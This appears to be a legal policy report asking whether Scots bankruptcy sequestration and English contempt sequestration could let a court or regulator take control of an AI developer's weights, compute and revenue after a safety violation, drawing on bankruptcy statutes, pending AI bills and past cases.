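# Sequestration as a model for taking control of an AI developer's assets after a safety violation

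## What sequestration is, and what an AI developer has that could be taken

Sequestration is a legal process that takes property from a party in default and gives it to an independent person to hold or deal with. In Scotland the word means bankruptcy, and in England it means a way of enforcing court orders. Neither process has anything to do with artificial intelligence, but this report uses them as an analogy to examine whether the law could remove assets from an AI developer that has broken a safety duty and put somebody else in charge of them.

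One reason to consider sequestration is that the usual penalties leave a developer holding the model's weights (the files of numbers that training produces), the compute (the chips and data centres that run them) and the records that would show what went wrong. A fine takes only money, and a suspension order requires a developer to stop or limit the development or use of a model without taking any of its assets.

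Recent American bills follow this pattern. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down after a serious incident. The company itself would then preserve the weights and the telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did) and confirm that it had obeyed. Government inspectors would check afterwards. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on injunctions and AI agents, argues that when a capability already exists, the law can order the model's destruction or prohibit its use, but both orders depend on the firm's own sworn certification. Weights can be copied quickly, and further training can make a derivative model hard to recognise.

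Fines can also be too small for a large developer. The bill's maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had $11.5 billion in revenue in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). That is roughly $126 million a day, so the maximum fine would cost the company about a sixth of its revenue for each day it disobeyed.

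### Two processes with one name

Scots sequestration transfers ownership of a debtor's estate, meaning all the property and rights that the process can reach, to a trustee. Under section 78 of the *Bankruptcy (Scotland) Act 2016*, the whole estate vests in the trustee "for the benefit of the creditors", which means that ownership passes by operation of law when the trustee is appointed, without the debtor signing anything. The trustee then distributes the estate to the creditors to settle their claims. Registers of Scotland, which keeps the country's property registers, notes in its manual page *Sequestration* that practically any person's estate can go through this process except a company's, for which there are separate insolvency procedures. Because the leading AI developers are companies, Scots sequestration can supply a design for them but could not apply to them as it stands.

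In England, the family courts' rules allow sequestration when a person disobeys a court order, either by missing the deadline for something it requires or by doing something it forbids, and the court gives permission (the 2016 version of *Part 37 Applications and Proceedings in Relation to Contempt of Court*). Officers called sequestrators then take hold of the person's property and keep it until the person purges the contempt by obeying the order or otherwise satisfying the court. The civil courts had the same remedy, and Albion Chambers, a set of barristers, notes that the civil rules have called it "confiscation of assets" since October 2020.

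Only the Scots process exists for the sake of creditors, though people commonly assume that both do. *CH v RN & Ors*, an English judgment published by the National Archives, shows the English process being used for a purpose far from debt collection, a parent's attempt to recover a child from India. On 19 May 2006 the court found the defendant in contempt of an order made the previous November, and the writ of sequestration was issued the same day. Four days later the court directed the sequestrators to pay £25,000 from the seized assets towards recovering the child and the legal costs, and they took possession of bank accounts and a property. The child returned in September. A creditor can also use the English process if the debtor has missed a deadline for payment, but the creditor's right to use it rests on the debtor's breach of a court order. Ireland has a similar remedy, and legalblog.ie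 explains that the order there gives the creditor no interest in the assets and that the sequestrator owes duties to the court.

For AI, the difference matters mainly because the two processes have different triggers. A rich developer can break a safety duty while paying every bill on time, and bankruptcy law would not apply to it. The English trigger fits better, but the Scots process gives the person who takes over much more power.

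### Owning, holding and being forbidden to use

That difference in power depends on whether a person owns a thing, possesses it, or is legally allowed to use it. The owner of a car may sell it. A garage that has the car and its keys possesses it and can stop the owner driving away, but has no right to sell it. A driver who has lost their licence still owns the car and has the keys, but the law forbids them to drive, which keeps them off the road only if they obey.

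Scots sequestration transfers ownership to the trustee, who can then sell the assets, whereas English sequestration transfers only possession. The Supreme Court of Tasmania's *Writ of Sequestration* (2019), an Australian form of the English remedy, commands the sheriff to enter the defaulting party's land, collect the rents and profits, gather in the goods, and keep everything "under sequestration in your hands" until the party clears the contempt. In older English cases, courts refused to allow the sale of sequestrated land. According to Alexi, a legal research service, the English judge Baker J later explained in *Mir v Mir* that courts at the time had no practical way to pass good title without the owner's cooperation.

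Freezing orders and suspension orders, like the loss of a driving licence, restrict what a party may do without transferring its property. A freezing order, for example, forbids a party to dispose of its assets. Such orders can also keep property from a trustee. The Accountant in Bankruptcy's *Notes for Guidance*, the official guide to the Scots process, explain that property under a restraint order, a criminal-law ban on dealing with suspected proceeds of crime, does not vest in the trustee. Anyone designing a trusteeship for AI developers would have to resolve the same kind of conflict, because a regulator would probably have suspended the model before a trustee took over.

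### Weights, training, running and compute

How well ownership, possession and prohibition apply to an AI developer depends on what its assets physically are. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a model as a set of "parameter values or weights" that fix a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. The weights are a very large set of numbers that determine the arithmetic for turning a question into an answer.

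The weights get their values through training. A program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in the House, would cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many. Training is therefore slow and expensive, but it produces a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Taking one copy from a developer does not show that the developer has no others, so possession means much less for weights than for a house.

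A model's weights do nothing until they are loaded onto chips and run, which engineers call inference. A running model can answer users or act as an agent that writes code, sends messages and operates other software. Somebody has to manage it from hour to hour, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* gives some idea of the controls involved: stopping inference, cutting off one user or all of them, reducing the compute available to the model, disabling a single capability, or moving dependent services to an earlier version. A person who took over a running model would also take over these management decisions.

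A developer that owns its computing chips has physical property that an officer could seize, but one that rents them has a contract with a cloud company, which has broken no safety duty. Outsiders cannot always tell which is the case. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, controls a supercomputer called Colossus, which has 200,000 chips worth about $4 billion. Trout (2025) could not establish in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* whether xAI owned or rented them. Suppliers can also be investors. In February 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. The same announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), covered a partnership with Amazon and a supply of compute from Nvidia.

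Revenue is the most ordinary of these assets, since courts have long had ways to intercept money. But no legal process transfers employees to a trustee. Trout observes that the assets of the smaller AI companies consist mostly of intangibles and people's skills, and that California, where many of those people work, does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. A trustee could therefore get the weights and the chips but lose the engineers who understand them.

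### The judgment-proof problem

The standard economic argument for going beyond damages is that some firms could not pay them. A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to compensate the people it might harm. Since it cannot lose more than it has, the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should.

Suppose a firm worth $5 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm to the public is $200 million, but the firm's expected loss is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. A $100 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth its price to the public, but the firm would have no financial reason to buy it. In general, a firm with assets *A*, facing a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, expects to pay *p* × min(*A*, *H*), where min means the smaller of the two.

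Trout reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability. He also describes an opposing effect. A nearly insolvent firm might have lost the money it spends on safety to claimants anyway, so safety costs the firm less. But this applies only to precautions that lower the probability of an accident, and it matters little when that probability is already small, as with rare catastrophes.

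Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, tested whether AI developers are judgment-proof by considering whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, with assets and yearly revenues each in the hundreds of billions. He thought many of the start-ups would plausibly fail. Anthropic then had a valuation of about $60 billion and annualised revenue of about $2 billion, though he thought it might raise the money from investors. OpenAI, valued at $300 billion, might do the same or might collapse if its investors lost confidence. xAI, valued at $80 billion, seemed safer because of its hardware and its owner's fortune.

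The figures for the two largest start-ups are now badly out of date. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion* (2026). The IPO and a private placement together raised about $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*), about six times the $20 billion liability in Trout's test. OpenAI's reported valuation had reached $1.25 trillion by the same month (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A $20 billion judgment would probably not bankrupt either company today.

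This weakens the judgment-proof argument as it applies to the largest developers but does not refute it. Twenty billion dollars is a limit on insurance, and a catastrophe could cost far more. A developer's valuation also depends on investors' expectations rather than cash on hand, and a disaster bad enough to produce a huge judgment would probably wreck those expectations. Sequestration would not fix that, because a trustee who takes over an estate does not add assets to it.

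The better argument for sequestration may come from Trout's conclusion, which surprised him, that judgment-proofness is not the main thing distorting developers' incentives. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times. The simple model leaves out future profits and everything else that people want from running such a company. If he is right, the prospect of losing control might deter executives whom damages do not, though this is an inference from his argument that nobody has tested.

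### Whether any law provides for this

As of 5 December 2026, no enacted law or published bill appears to let a trustee take control of an AI developer's assets after a safety breach. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable models). But ARI's policy paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (summer 2026) found no law in force that requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that California's law penalises failures to report serious incidents but creates no new liability for harm.

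The federal bills rely on orders and fines. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations could lead to prison. The bill does not provide for a trustee. It would also make its own procedure the only way for a federal agency to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a later sequestration statute that relied on the same ground would have to refer expressly to the Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since 23 July. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, from the same month, would leave the developer in custody of all its assets. A third bill would give the National Security Agency access to models before release, and King & Spalding's *From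 Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes that bill's sanction as a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

Under general law, an English court could already order sequestration against an AI company, as it could against any other company, but only if the company had disobeyed one of the court's orders. The rules for the process also developed around land, goods and bank accounts.

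## How a Scots trustee takes over an estate

The *Bankruptcy (Scotland) Act 2016* sets out the Scots process stage by stage. Most of the Act concerns people with fairly modest debts. Some of its rules would still be useful against an AI developer, particularly those that stop a debtor moving property out of reach while a court decides. Others depend on insolvency, so a safety law would have to replace them.

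### Who can start it

A debtor can apply for sequestration to the Accountant in Bankruptcy, a public officer who also keeps Scotland's register of insolvencies. Creditors instead petition the sheriff, a local court judge. Under the *Bankruptcy (Scotland) Act 2016*, the petitioning creditors must be owed at least £5,000 in total, and the debtor must be "apparently insolvent". A trustee can also petition if the debtor has signed a trust deed, a voluntary arrangement for paying creditors.

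Apparent insolvency depends on signs of non-payment rather than on the debtor's balance sheet. It arises, for example, if an officer of court serves a demand for a debt of £1,500 or more and the debtor neither meets it nor disputes it within three weeks. A rich debtor who ignored such a demand could therefore be apparently insolvent.

But sequestration requires a debt, and a finding that a developer broke a safety duty is not a debt. A regulator could create one by imposing a fine, but the developer could defeat the petition by paying the fine. Under section 23, the sheriff must not award sequestration if the debtor promptly pays the debt behind the petition and anything else it owes the petitioner.

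### The award and the interim trustee

When a creditor petitions, the sheriff first grants a warrant summoning the debtor to appear 6 to 14 days after the debtor receives the summons. If the petition meets the Act's requirements and the debtor shows no good reason against it, the sheriff must award sequestration. The sheriff can postpone the decision for up to 42 days if satisfied that the debtor will pay within that time.

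The sequestration then counts as having started on the day of the warrant, not the day of the award. Suppose the sheriff grants the warrant on 1 March and awards sequestration on 12 March. The trustee receives what the debtor owned on 1 March, including anything the debtor gave away in between. The court clerk sends the warrant to a public register immediately, so people dealing with the debtor can find out about it. (When debtors apply for their own sequestration, it starts on the day of the award.)

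Even with backdating, a debtor can still hide or destroy things before the award. To prevent this, the sheriff can appoint an interim trustee if the debtor consents or a creditor shows good reason. Under the *Bankruptcy (Scotland) Act 2016*, the interim trustee safeguards the estate until the sheriff decides the petition. The debtor still owns everything, but the interim trustee can demand money, valuables and business documents, put them in safe custody, and direct how the debtor manages the rest. With the sheriff's authority, the interim trustee can also search business premises and open locked places. A debtor who thinks a direction is unreasonable can challenge it but must normally obey in the meantime, and disobedience can lead to two years in prison.

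An interim trustee can carry on the debtor's business as far as necessary to safeguard the estate. Under the Accountant in Bankruptcy's guidance, the trustee must also take all reasonable steps to prevent further loss to the creditors. Interim trusteeship may be the part of the Act most worth copying for AI, since it lets somebody step in before a court has finally decided the case. Its purpose would need to change, though, because keeping a model in service might be the best way to preserve the developer's value but also allow the harm to continue.

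Once the sheriff awards sequestration, a permanent trustee takes over. The sheriff can appoint the interim trustee, if there is one, or a qualified insolvency practitioner whom the petitioner has nominated. Otherwise the sheriff must appoint the Accountant in Bankruptcy, so the process never fails because nobody is willing to be trustee.

### What vesting does that a prohibition does not

The House of Lords case *Burnett's Trustee v Grainger* shows how strong vesting is. Estates Gazette's *Burnett’s Trustee v Grainger and another* gives the price of the disputed flat as £45,000. The dates come from the Scottish Law Commission's *Report on Sharp v Thomson* (2007). In November 1990 the buyers, the Graingers, paid Ms Burnett, moved in and received the signed disposition, the deed that transfers land in Scotland, but nobody registered it at the time. On 29 May 1991 the sheriff sequestrated Ms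 Burnett's estate. Her trustee registered his own title to the flat on 10 December, and the Graingers' deed reached the register on 27 January 1992, seven weeks too late.

The sheriff found for the trustee, but on appeal the sheriff principal found for the buyers, the Graingers. The Court of Session reversed that decision, and in 2004 the House of Lords unanimously upheld the trustee's claim. Estates Gazette reports that the deed had given the buyers only a personal right against Ms Burnett until they registered it. The flat was still part of her "whole estate", so it vested in the trustee. Whichever side registered first would own the flat, whether or not the trustee knew about the sale.

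An order forbidding Ms Burnett to dispose of the flat would not have helped her creditors. By May 1991 she had already signed and handed over the deed, and the buyers could have completed the transfer themselves by registering it. A prohibition applies only to what a person does next, whereas vesting changes who has the right to the property, whether or not the debtor obeys or has done anything wrong.

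Under section 87 of the *Bankruptcy (Scotland) Act 2016*, a debtor's later dealings with the vested estate generally have no effect against the trustee. By contrast, if an owner sells something in breach of a prohibition, the court can punish the owner, but the buyer may keep the thing. The Act makes exceptions for some people who deal with the debtor without knowing of the sequestration, such as a buyer who pays for goods. It separately protects banks for transactions made before they receive the trustee's notice.

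The trustee also has to register to become full owner of land. For moveable property, meaning almost everything else, section 78(8) treats the trustee as having taken delivery on the date of sequestration. The trustee can therefore own a computer before anyone has found it, but still has to find it and any copies of the files on it.

### Whether the result was fair

The trustee kept both the flat and the £45,000. Gretton (2004), in *Ownership and Insolvency*, agrees that this was grossly unfair to the buyers, the Graingers, but defends the decision. An insolvent estate cannot pay everyone, so any favour to one claimant comes at the expense of the others, who are not before the court. The Graingers were also better off than the other claimants because they were entitled to compensation from their solicitors.

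The judges were less comfortable with the result. Burrow (2004) reports in *The race is on (again)* that Lord Hoffmann thought it unfair and unnecessary. Lord Hope suggested that the deed could have avoided the problem by declaring that Ms Burnett held the flat in trust for the buyers until they registered. Gretton doubts that such a clause would work, because secret trusts defeat the purpose of a public register.

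Gretton's defence depends on the debtor being unable to pay all its creditors, which would not be true of a solvent developer. If a trustee took back something that a customer had already paid for, the other creditors would gain nothing, because the developer could pay them anyway. A safety statute could protect such customers much better than bankruptcy law does, unless leaving the asset with them would be dangerous.

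Buyers have had more protection since a 2007 reform. The rule, now in section 78(3) and (4), stops the trustee from completing title to land for 28 days after notice of the sequestration enters the register. The Scottish Law Commission calls this a "race-handicap" rule. It would not have helped the Graingers, because the trustee waited more than six months to register and still registered before them. The reform also protects some people who receive a deed from the debtor shortly after the sequestration without knowing about it. That protection covers intangible property as well as land, so in an AI case it could help an unsuspecting buyer of a developer's intellectual property.

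### What stays out, and what comes in later

Some property does not vest in the trustee. Under section 88 of the *Bankruptcy (Scotland) Act 2016*, the debtor keeps essential household goods and other things that creditors cannot seize. Property the debtor holds on trust for somebody else also stays outside the estate. Secured creditors keep any rights that rank ahead of the trustee's, so a bank with a valid security over a data centre would still come first.

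Property under a criminal restraint order does not vest in the trustee at the start, but it can pass to the trustee when a court lifts the order. That sequence makes sense for suspected proceeds of crime. It would be the wrong way round for an AI model, because the trustee would get the model only after the regulator had lifted the suspension on it.

Property that the debtor acquires within four years of the date of sequestration automatically vests in the trustee on the day of acquisition, if it would have vested had the debtor owned it at the start. The debtor must report it immediately, and failing to do so is a crime. The debtor keeps new income, subject to rules about contributions to the creditors, but income from the vested estate goes to the trustee. Applied to an AI developer, these rules would give the trustee any chips the developer bought after the takeover and any fees from a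 model that had already vested. They would not give the trustee what the founders acquired through a new company, because that company would be a separate legal person from the debtor.

### Money that has not arrived yet

Section 78(9) deals with contingent interests, which are rights that depend on something that may never happen. It transfers them to the trustee as if the debtor had signed them over on the date of sequestration and notified the other party.

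Suppose an investor has promised a developer $10 billion, with $4 billion payable at signing and $6 billion when a new data centre opens. The sheriff awards sequestration before the data centre opens. Whatever remains of the $4 billion vests in the trustee as ordinary property. The conditional right to the $6 billion also vests in the trustee, so if the data centre opens two years later, the investor must pay the trustee. If it still has not opened four years after the date of sequestration, the conditional right returns to the developer under section 78(10).

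The trustee acquires the developer's right to the investor's second payment, subject to all its conditions. If the contract lets the investor withdraw when the management changes, the investor could still withdraw. If the investor was never obliged to make the second payment, the developer had only a hope of receiving it, which probably cannot vest in the trustee. Funding paid in return for new shares raises another problem, because owning a company's assets does not give the trustee the power to issue its shares. A developer that depends on such funding could therefore run short of money soon after a takeover. A new statute would have to address this.

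### Collecting, paying and ending

The trustee next gathers in the estate. Anyone who holds property that vested after the sequestration began must hand it over on seeing a certified copy of the trustee's appointment. Under section 24 of the *Bankruptcy (Scotland) Act 2016*, creditors who seized the debtor's goods or bank accounts in the 60 days before the sequestration must give what they seized to the trustee, though they can recover their expenses.

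Section 129 sets the order of payment: the costs of the process, preferred debts, ordinary debts, interest, and finally postponed debts. Any money left goes back to the debtor. A solvent developer would have enough to pay everyone, so the order would hardly matter and most of the value would return to the company.

Discharge frees the debtor from the old debts but does not give the estate back. According to Registers of Scotland's *L05 Insolvency, Receivership and Liquidation*, the 2007 reform shortened the wait for discharge from three years to one, although a trustee could ask for longer.

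A sheriff can undo a sequestration by recalling the award, if somebody asks for this and it is appropriate in all the circumstances. Recall returns everyone, as far as practicable, to the position they would have been in without the sequestration. But it does not cancel transactions that the trustee has already made with people acting in good faith. If a trustee had sold a developer's model to an innocent buyer, the developer would not get it back through recall.

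### Why a company cannot go through it

The main obstacle to using this process against an AI developer is section 6(2)(a) of the *Bankruptcy (Scotland) Act 2016*, which rules out the sequestration of "a company registered under the Companies Act 2006". The next paragraph rules out limited liability partnerships. A British subsidiary of an American developer would normally be a registered company, so it could not be sequestrated.

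It is less clear whether the American parent can be sequestrated, and it would be unwise to build a safety regime on that possibility. Section 6(1) allows the sequestration of a "body corporate", and a company incorporated in Delaware is not registered under the 2006 Act. But section 6(2)(c) also excludes any entity for which other legislation makes sequestration incompetent, even by implication, and the Scottish courts have a separate power to wind up foreign companies. A petitioner would also have to show apparent insolvency and a connection with Scotland, such as a recent place of business there.

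Companies go through liquidation or administration instead of sequestration. In liquidation, also called winding up, a liquidator collects the company's assets, pays its debts and distributes any surplus, after which the company normally ceases to exist. The Scottish Law Commission explains that the liquidator takes over from the directors in acting for the company but does not become the owner of its assets. A court can order the assets to vest in the liquidator but very rarely does. Liquidation does not always require insolvency. The members of a solvent company can choose it, and a court can order it on several grounds.

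A liquidator can achieve much of what a trustee can without owning anything. Gretton recalls *Gibson v Hunter Home Designs*, a case from the 1970s in which a buyer paid a company for property but had not received a deed when the company went into liquidation. The buyer lost the property because it still belonged to the company, which the liquidator now controlled.

Administration is mainly for companies that might survive. The administrator manages the company's business and property as its agent, but the company still owns the property. The directors need the administrator's consent to use their management powers in a way that would interfere with the administrator's work. The first aim is to rescue the company as a going concern, and creditors generally cannot enforce their claims while the administrator tries. A court can appoint an administrator only if the company is, or is likely to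 become, unable to pay its debts, with an exception for certain secured lenders.

| Process | Who controls the assets | Who owns them | Is insolvency necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequestration | The trustee | The trustee, for the creditors | Yes |
| Liquidation | The liquidator | The company, unless a court orders otherwise | No |
| Administration | The administrator | The company | Usually |

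Administration looks closer than sequestration to what a regulator would want, because it keeps the business together and replaces the people in charge. It also leaves ownership with the company, which avoids having to transfer thousands of contracts and licences. But vesting the assets in a trustee separates them from the company more completely, which could be an advantage if the regulator expected the old management or the shareholders to keep fighting for control.

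### What a new law would have to supply

Legislators could adapt several parts of the 2016 Act without much change, including the interim trustee, the backdating, the rule against later dealings and the automatic vesting of new property. But they would have to replace apparent insolvency with a safety breach as the trigger, and give a regulator the right to petition without being a creditor. They would also need a new version of section 23 stating what a developer could do to prevent the award, since paying a debt would not remedy a safety breach.

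The trustee's purpose would also have to change. Section 50(9) requires the trustee to recover and manage the estate only so far as doing so would benefit the estate financially and serve the creditors' interests. Under that rule, a trustee could have good reason not to pay for an expensive safety investigation. The law would have to specify whose interests the trustee served instead, and which duty came first when safety conflicted with the estate's value.

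A safety trusteeship would also need rules for a solvent business. Bankruptcy law is designed for a trustee who will sell most of the estate and share out the money. An AI developer would still have customers to serve, and the trustee would need a clear power to keep paying its staff and suppliers on time, possibly for years. The law would also have to provide for the assets to go back to the developer once it had put the breach right. Recall is the nearest existing procedure, but it is meant to restore the position as if the sequestration had never happened, whereas a safety trustee might have changed the AI model in the meantime.

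The Scottish Parliament probably could not do all this alone. The Scottish Law Commission notes that the Scottish Parliament can change the process of winding up a company, but the grounds for winding up and its general legal effect are matters for the UK Parliament at Westminster. A new way of taking over solvent companies would almost certainly have to come from Westminster too.

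## How an English court holds the property of a party in contempt

An English court can sequester a company's property only after the company has broken one of the court's orders. The company can recover the property by purging the contempt.

### From an order to a finding of contempt

An order that could lead to sequestration normally carries a penal notice, a prominent warning on the front about what may happen to anyone who disobeys. The current rules, published by the Ministry of Justice, list a fine, imprisonment and "confiscation of assets" among the possible penalties. If the order is against a company, the notice also warns the directors and officers that the court may punish them personally.

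The claimant normally has to deliver the order to the defendant in person. Judges sometimes relax such formalities. Albion Chambers' *Confiscation of Assets (‘Writs of Sequestration’)* (2021) gives the example of *ICBC Standard Bank v Erdenet Mining Corp*, in which the court stressed the importance of the penal notice but waived the strict requirements.

If the defendant disobeys, the claimant applies to the court with sworn written evidence that sets out the order's terms and the facts of the breach in date order. The court can also start contempt proceedings itself. Either way, the court must be sure of the contempt beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. The defendant may stay silent, but the court may draw conclusions from that.

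A claimant needs the court's permission to make some contempt applications. Permission is not needed to allege that a party disobeyed an order in an existing High Court case, but it is needed to allege that someone knowingly made a false statement in an affidavit. A claimant could therefore apply without permission against an AI developer that kept a model running after an order to stop, but would need permission to allege that the developer had lied in an affidavit about deleting the weights. If the order had required the developer to delete the weights, the claimant could allege the failure to delete them instead, which would not need permission.

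Contempt would be hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt when most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has proposed a lower standard of proof for some orders. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, courts could order sequestration as an interim remedy if a breach was more likely than not, without finding anyone in contempt. The barristers' magazine Counsel reports that the Commission was concerned that existing measures mainly punish people and do not necessarily make them obey. The Commission published the first part of its final report, on liability, in November 2025 and planned a second part for 2026. In its June 2026 annual report, the Law Commission (2026) still listed contempt among its 18 current projects.

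### The rules before and after October 2020

Until October 2020, Part 81 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998) covered every kind of sequestration. The old rule 81.20 gave the same grounds for a writ as the family courts' rules and also covered undertakings, which are formal promises to the court.

The rule-makers then confined Part 81 to contempt. According to their consultation document, which Albion Chambers quotes, they replaced "sequestration" with "confiscation" because people without lawyers found the old word difficult. They also described the remedy as particularly useful for making companies and other bodies pay fines. The new word is easier to understand, but it wrongly suggests that the owner has lost the property for good. The barristers think the principles behind the old writ still apply.

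The change left a gap in the rules for claimants who want a writ to enforce an order but do not ask the court to punish a contempt. In November 2020, the rules on *Writs and Warrants* (2020) in Part 83 still referred these claimants to Part 81, which no longer covered them. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2021* (2021) completed the separation the following April. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 83* now treats the writ of sequestration as a writ of execution, a way of enforcing a judgment. Under *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, a claimant using Part 83 always needs the court's permission and must apply to a High Court judge with sworn evidence.

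Whichever route a claimant takes, a judge may ask whether something less drastic would work. Shepherd (2017), in *Committal Proceedings and Contempt of Court*, advises lawyers that they may need to try alternatives, such as requesting information or cross-examining the defendant about assets, before applying. He recommends setting out every attempt in the supporting affidavit.

### The writ and the sequestrators

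In the old form of the writ, the court addressed at least four commissioners, any two or three of whom could act. HK Historical Laws' *The Rules of the Supreme Court* (1988) contains Hong Kong's version of the English form. The court expressed confidence in the commissioners' "prudence and fidelity" and gave them much the same instructions as the Tasmanian writ gives the sheriff. They had to hold the property until the defendant had cleared the contempt and the court had made a further order, so a defendant who obeyed still had to go back to court to recover it.

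Irish sequestration has the same common-law roots, and legalblog.ie describes the sequestrator's duties there. The sequestrator gives a bond as security, accounts for all receipts and payments, and owes a duty of care to the party in default. The law also treats the sequestrator as acting on the creditor's instructions, so the creditor may have to compensate an outsider who suffers harm. An AI regulator in the creditor's position might be liable to a business that lost money because a sequestrator cut off a service.

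The writ binds the assets from the day of issue but, unlike vesting, does not transfer ownership. It also creates no charge, which would be a right to be paid out of a particular asset ahead of other creditors. A regulator that obtained a writ would therefore get no priority if the developer later became insolvent.

Sequestrators can take only property that belongs to the defendant. As in the Scots process, they cannot take assets that the defendant holds on trust. They also cannot take assets that secure another party's debt or that cannot legally be transferred. For an AI developer, this would exclude rented chips and probably a mortgaged data centre.

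### What banks and other third parties must do

Third parties hold much of a company's property, so sequestration depends on how they respond. In the National Industrial Relations Court case *In re Goad v. Amalgamated Union of Engineering Workers (Engineering Section)* (1973), Midland Bank knew about a writ against a union but refused to pay the sequestrators without a court order. The court had to consider what third parties must do after a writ, how this fitted with the bank's duty of confidence to its customer, and who should pay the legal costs. Lawyers generally cite the case for the rule that a third party who knows of a writ must not knowingly obstruct the sequestrators.

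A bank may do much more than avoid obstructing a sequestration. After a court ordered the sequestration of the miners' union's assets in 1984, Lloyds Bank told its branches to telephone head office immediately if they held accounts or assets in certain names. An opposition MP read the circular out in the House of Commons and complained that one of the people named was a press officer who had never held an elected post in the union (Hansard, 1984).

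Carelessness can also put a third party in contempt. In *Z Bank v DI* (1994), the judge found a bank seriously negligent after numerous breaches of a court order had let large sums disappear, and he ordered sequestration against the bank itself. A cloud company that learned of a writ against an AI developer and then let the developer copy its weights to another country would run a similar risk.

### How courts came to allow sale

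The old ban on selling sequestrated land worked badly against a defendant who had gone abroad and could manage without the property.

In *Mir v Mir* (1992), the defendant had taken a child from England to Pakistan in breach of a custody order. According to Alexi, the court first let the other parent rent out the sequestrated property and borrow against it. When the defendant still did not return, the other parent asked to sell the property and use the money for legal proceedings in Pakistan.

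Baker J relied on the practical point about title and on his earlier judgment in *Richardson v Richardson* (1989), where he wrote, "Ancient tools need if possible to be adapted for use in modern conditions." A court did not have to follow the old practice if doing so would defeat the purpose of the sequestration.

This reasoning makes sale a way to secure obedience when holding the property has failed. It would not justify selling a developer's model just because the model was valuable. A sale might make compliance harder, for example if the court had ordered the developer to withdraw the model and the buyer wanted to use it.

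### Paying to recover a child

In *CH v RN*, a mother had taken her child to India at the end of a visit. The court released £25,000 of her seized assets to the father's solicitors, so her property helped pay for putting the breach right.

The costs kept the sequestration going for years after the child's return in September 2006. Scriven (2009), in *CH v RN & Ors*, recorded that assessing the father's legal costs took until November 2007. After failing to reach a settlement with the mother, the sequestrators asked the court in May 2008 for permission to turn her assets into money to pay those costs and their own.

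The mother then said that the main assets really belonged to her own mother and brother. The court gave all three time to provide evidence, but none did. In November 2008 Scriven decided to give the sequestrators the directions they wanted, but nobody had renewed the writ. Under the rules at the time, a writ of execution lasted only 12 months unless the court renewed it.

Scriven held in April 2009 that the writ did not need renewal. It had been fully executed within a year, either when the sequestrators took possession or when the child returned, and only the assets remained to be administered. The mother had never formally applied to purge her contempt, though she said she had handed over the child and apologised.

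An AI developer could cause a similar delay by claiming that its weights belonged to a foreign subsidiary or an investor. A safety statute might set a short deadline for such claims and let the sequestrator keep the disputed asset in the meantime.

### The miners' union and the money abroad

The best-known example of a rich organisation resisting sequestration is the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) in 1984. During a national strike, two working miners sued the union. On 28 September Nicholls J ordered the union not to describe the strike in Yorkshire as official, because it had broken its own rules in calling the strike. According to Hansard (1984), the union's leaders knew about the order but kept calling the strike official.

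On 10 October the judge fined the union £200,000 and gave it 14 days to pay. It did not pay, so he appointed sequestrators from the accountancy firm Price Waterhouse. The Attorney-General, the government's chief legal adviser, later said the appointment was made on 26 October, though Hansard records an MP referring to the sequestration order on 25 October.

By about 11 November the sequestrators had seized only £8,500. The union had moved £8.25 million abroad, more than 40 times the fine, and the sequestrators had to look for it in Dublin, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The Attorney-General told Parliament that the money had left the country as early as March, about six months before the order the union disobeyed. Neither that order nor the later writ could have stopped the transfers. The catalogue entry for *Armstrong minute to Walker*, a declassified government paper, mentions that the security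 services helped trace the assets.

The sequestrators also had trouble paying for the search. Hansard records that the Irish court wanted a bond for £2,500 and that the sequestrators struggled to find an insurer to provide it. They had set aside £50,000 of their own money to spend before going back to the English court, which had no funds to offer them. The Attorney-General then promised that the government would cover their reasonable costs, and they obtained the bond. He said he was protecting the authority of the courts, but opposition MPs accused him of taking sides in the strike and pointed out that Price Waterhouse had not asked him for help. A regulator that appointed a sequestrator for an AI developer would face the same suspicion if it had to find the money after the dispute had started, so a permanent fund would be better.

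In separate proceedings, the English High Court removed the union's three trustees and appointed a receiver to hold the funds for the union until the trial. Learning on Screen's *Miners strike* (1984) lists a 3 December news report on the removal of union executives as trustees, which involved both the High Court and the Court of Appeal. The Attorney-General told MPs that the judge who appointed the receiver apparently thought bringing the money home was in ordinary members' interests. Sequestration could not bring it back while those controlling the funds refused to cooperate. The receiver had authority to pursue the money in any country on the union's behalf.

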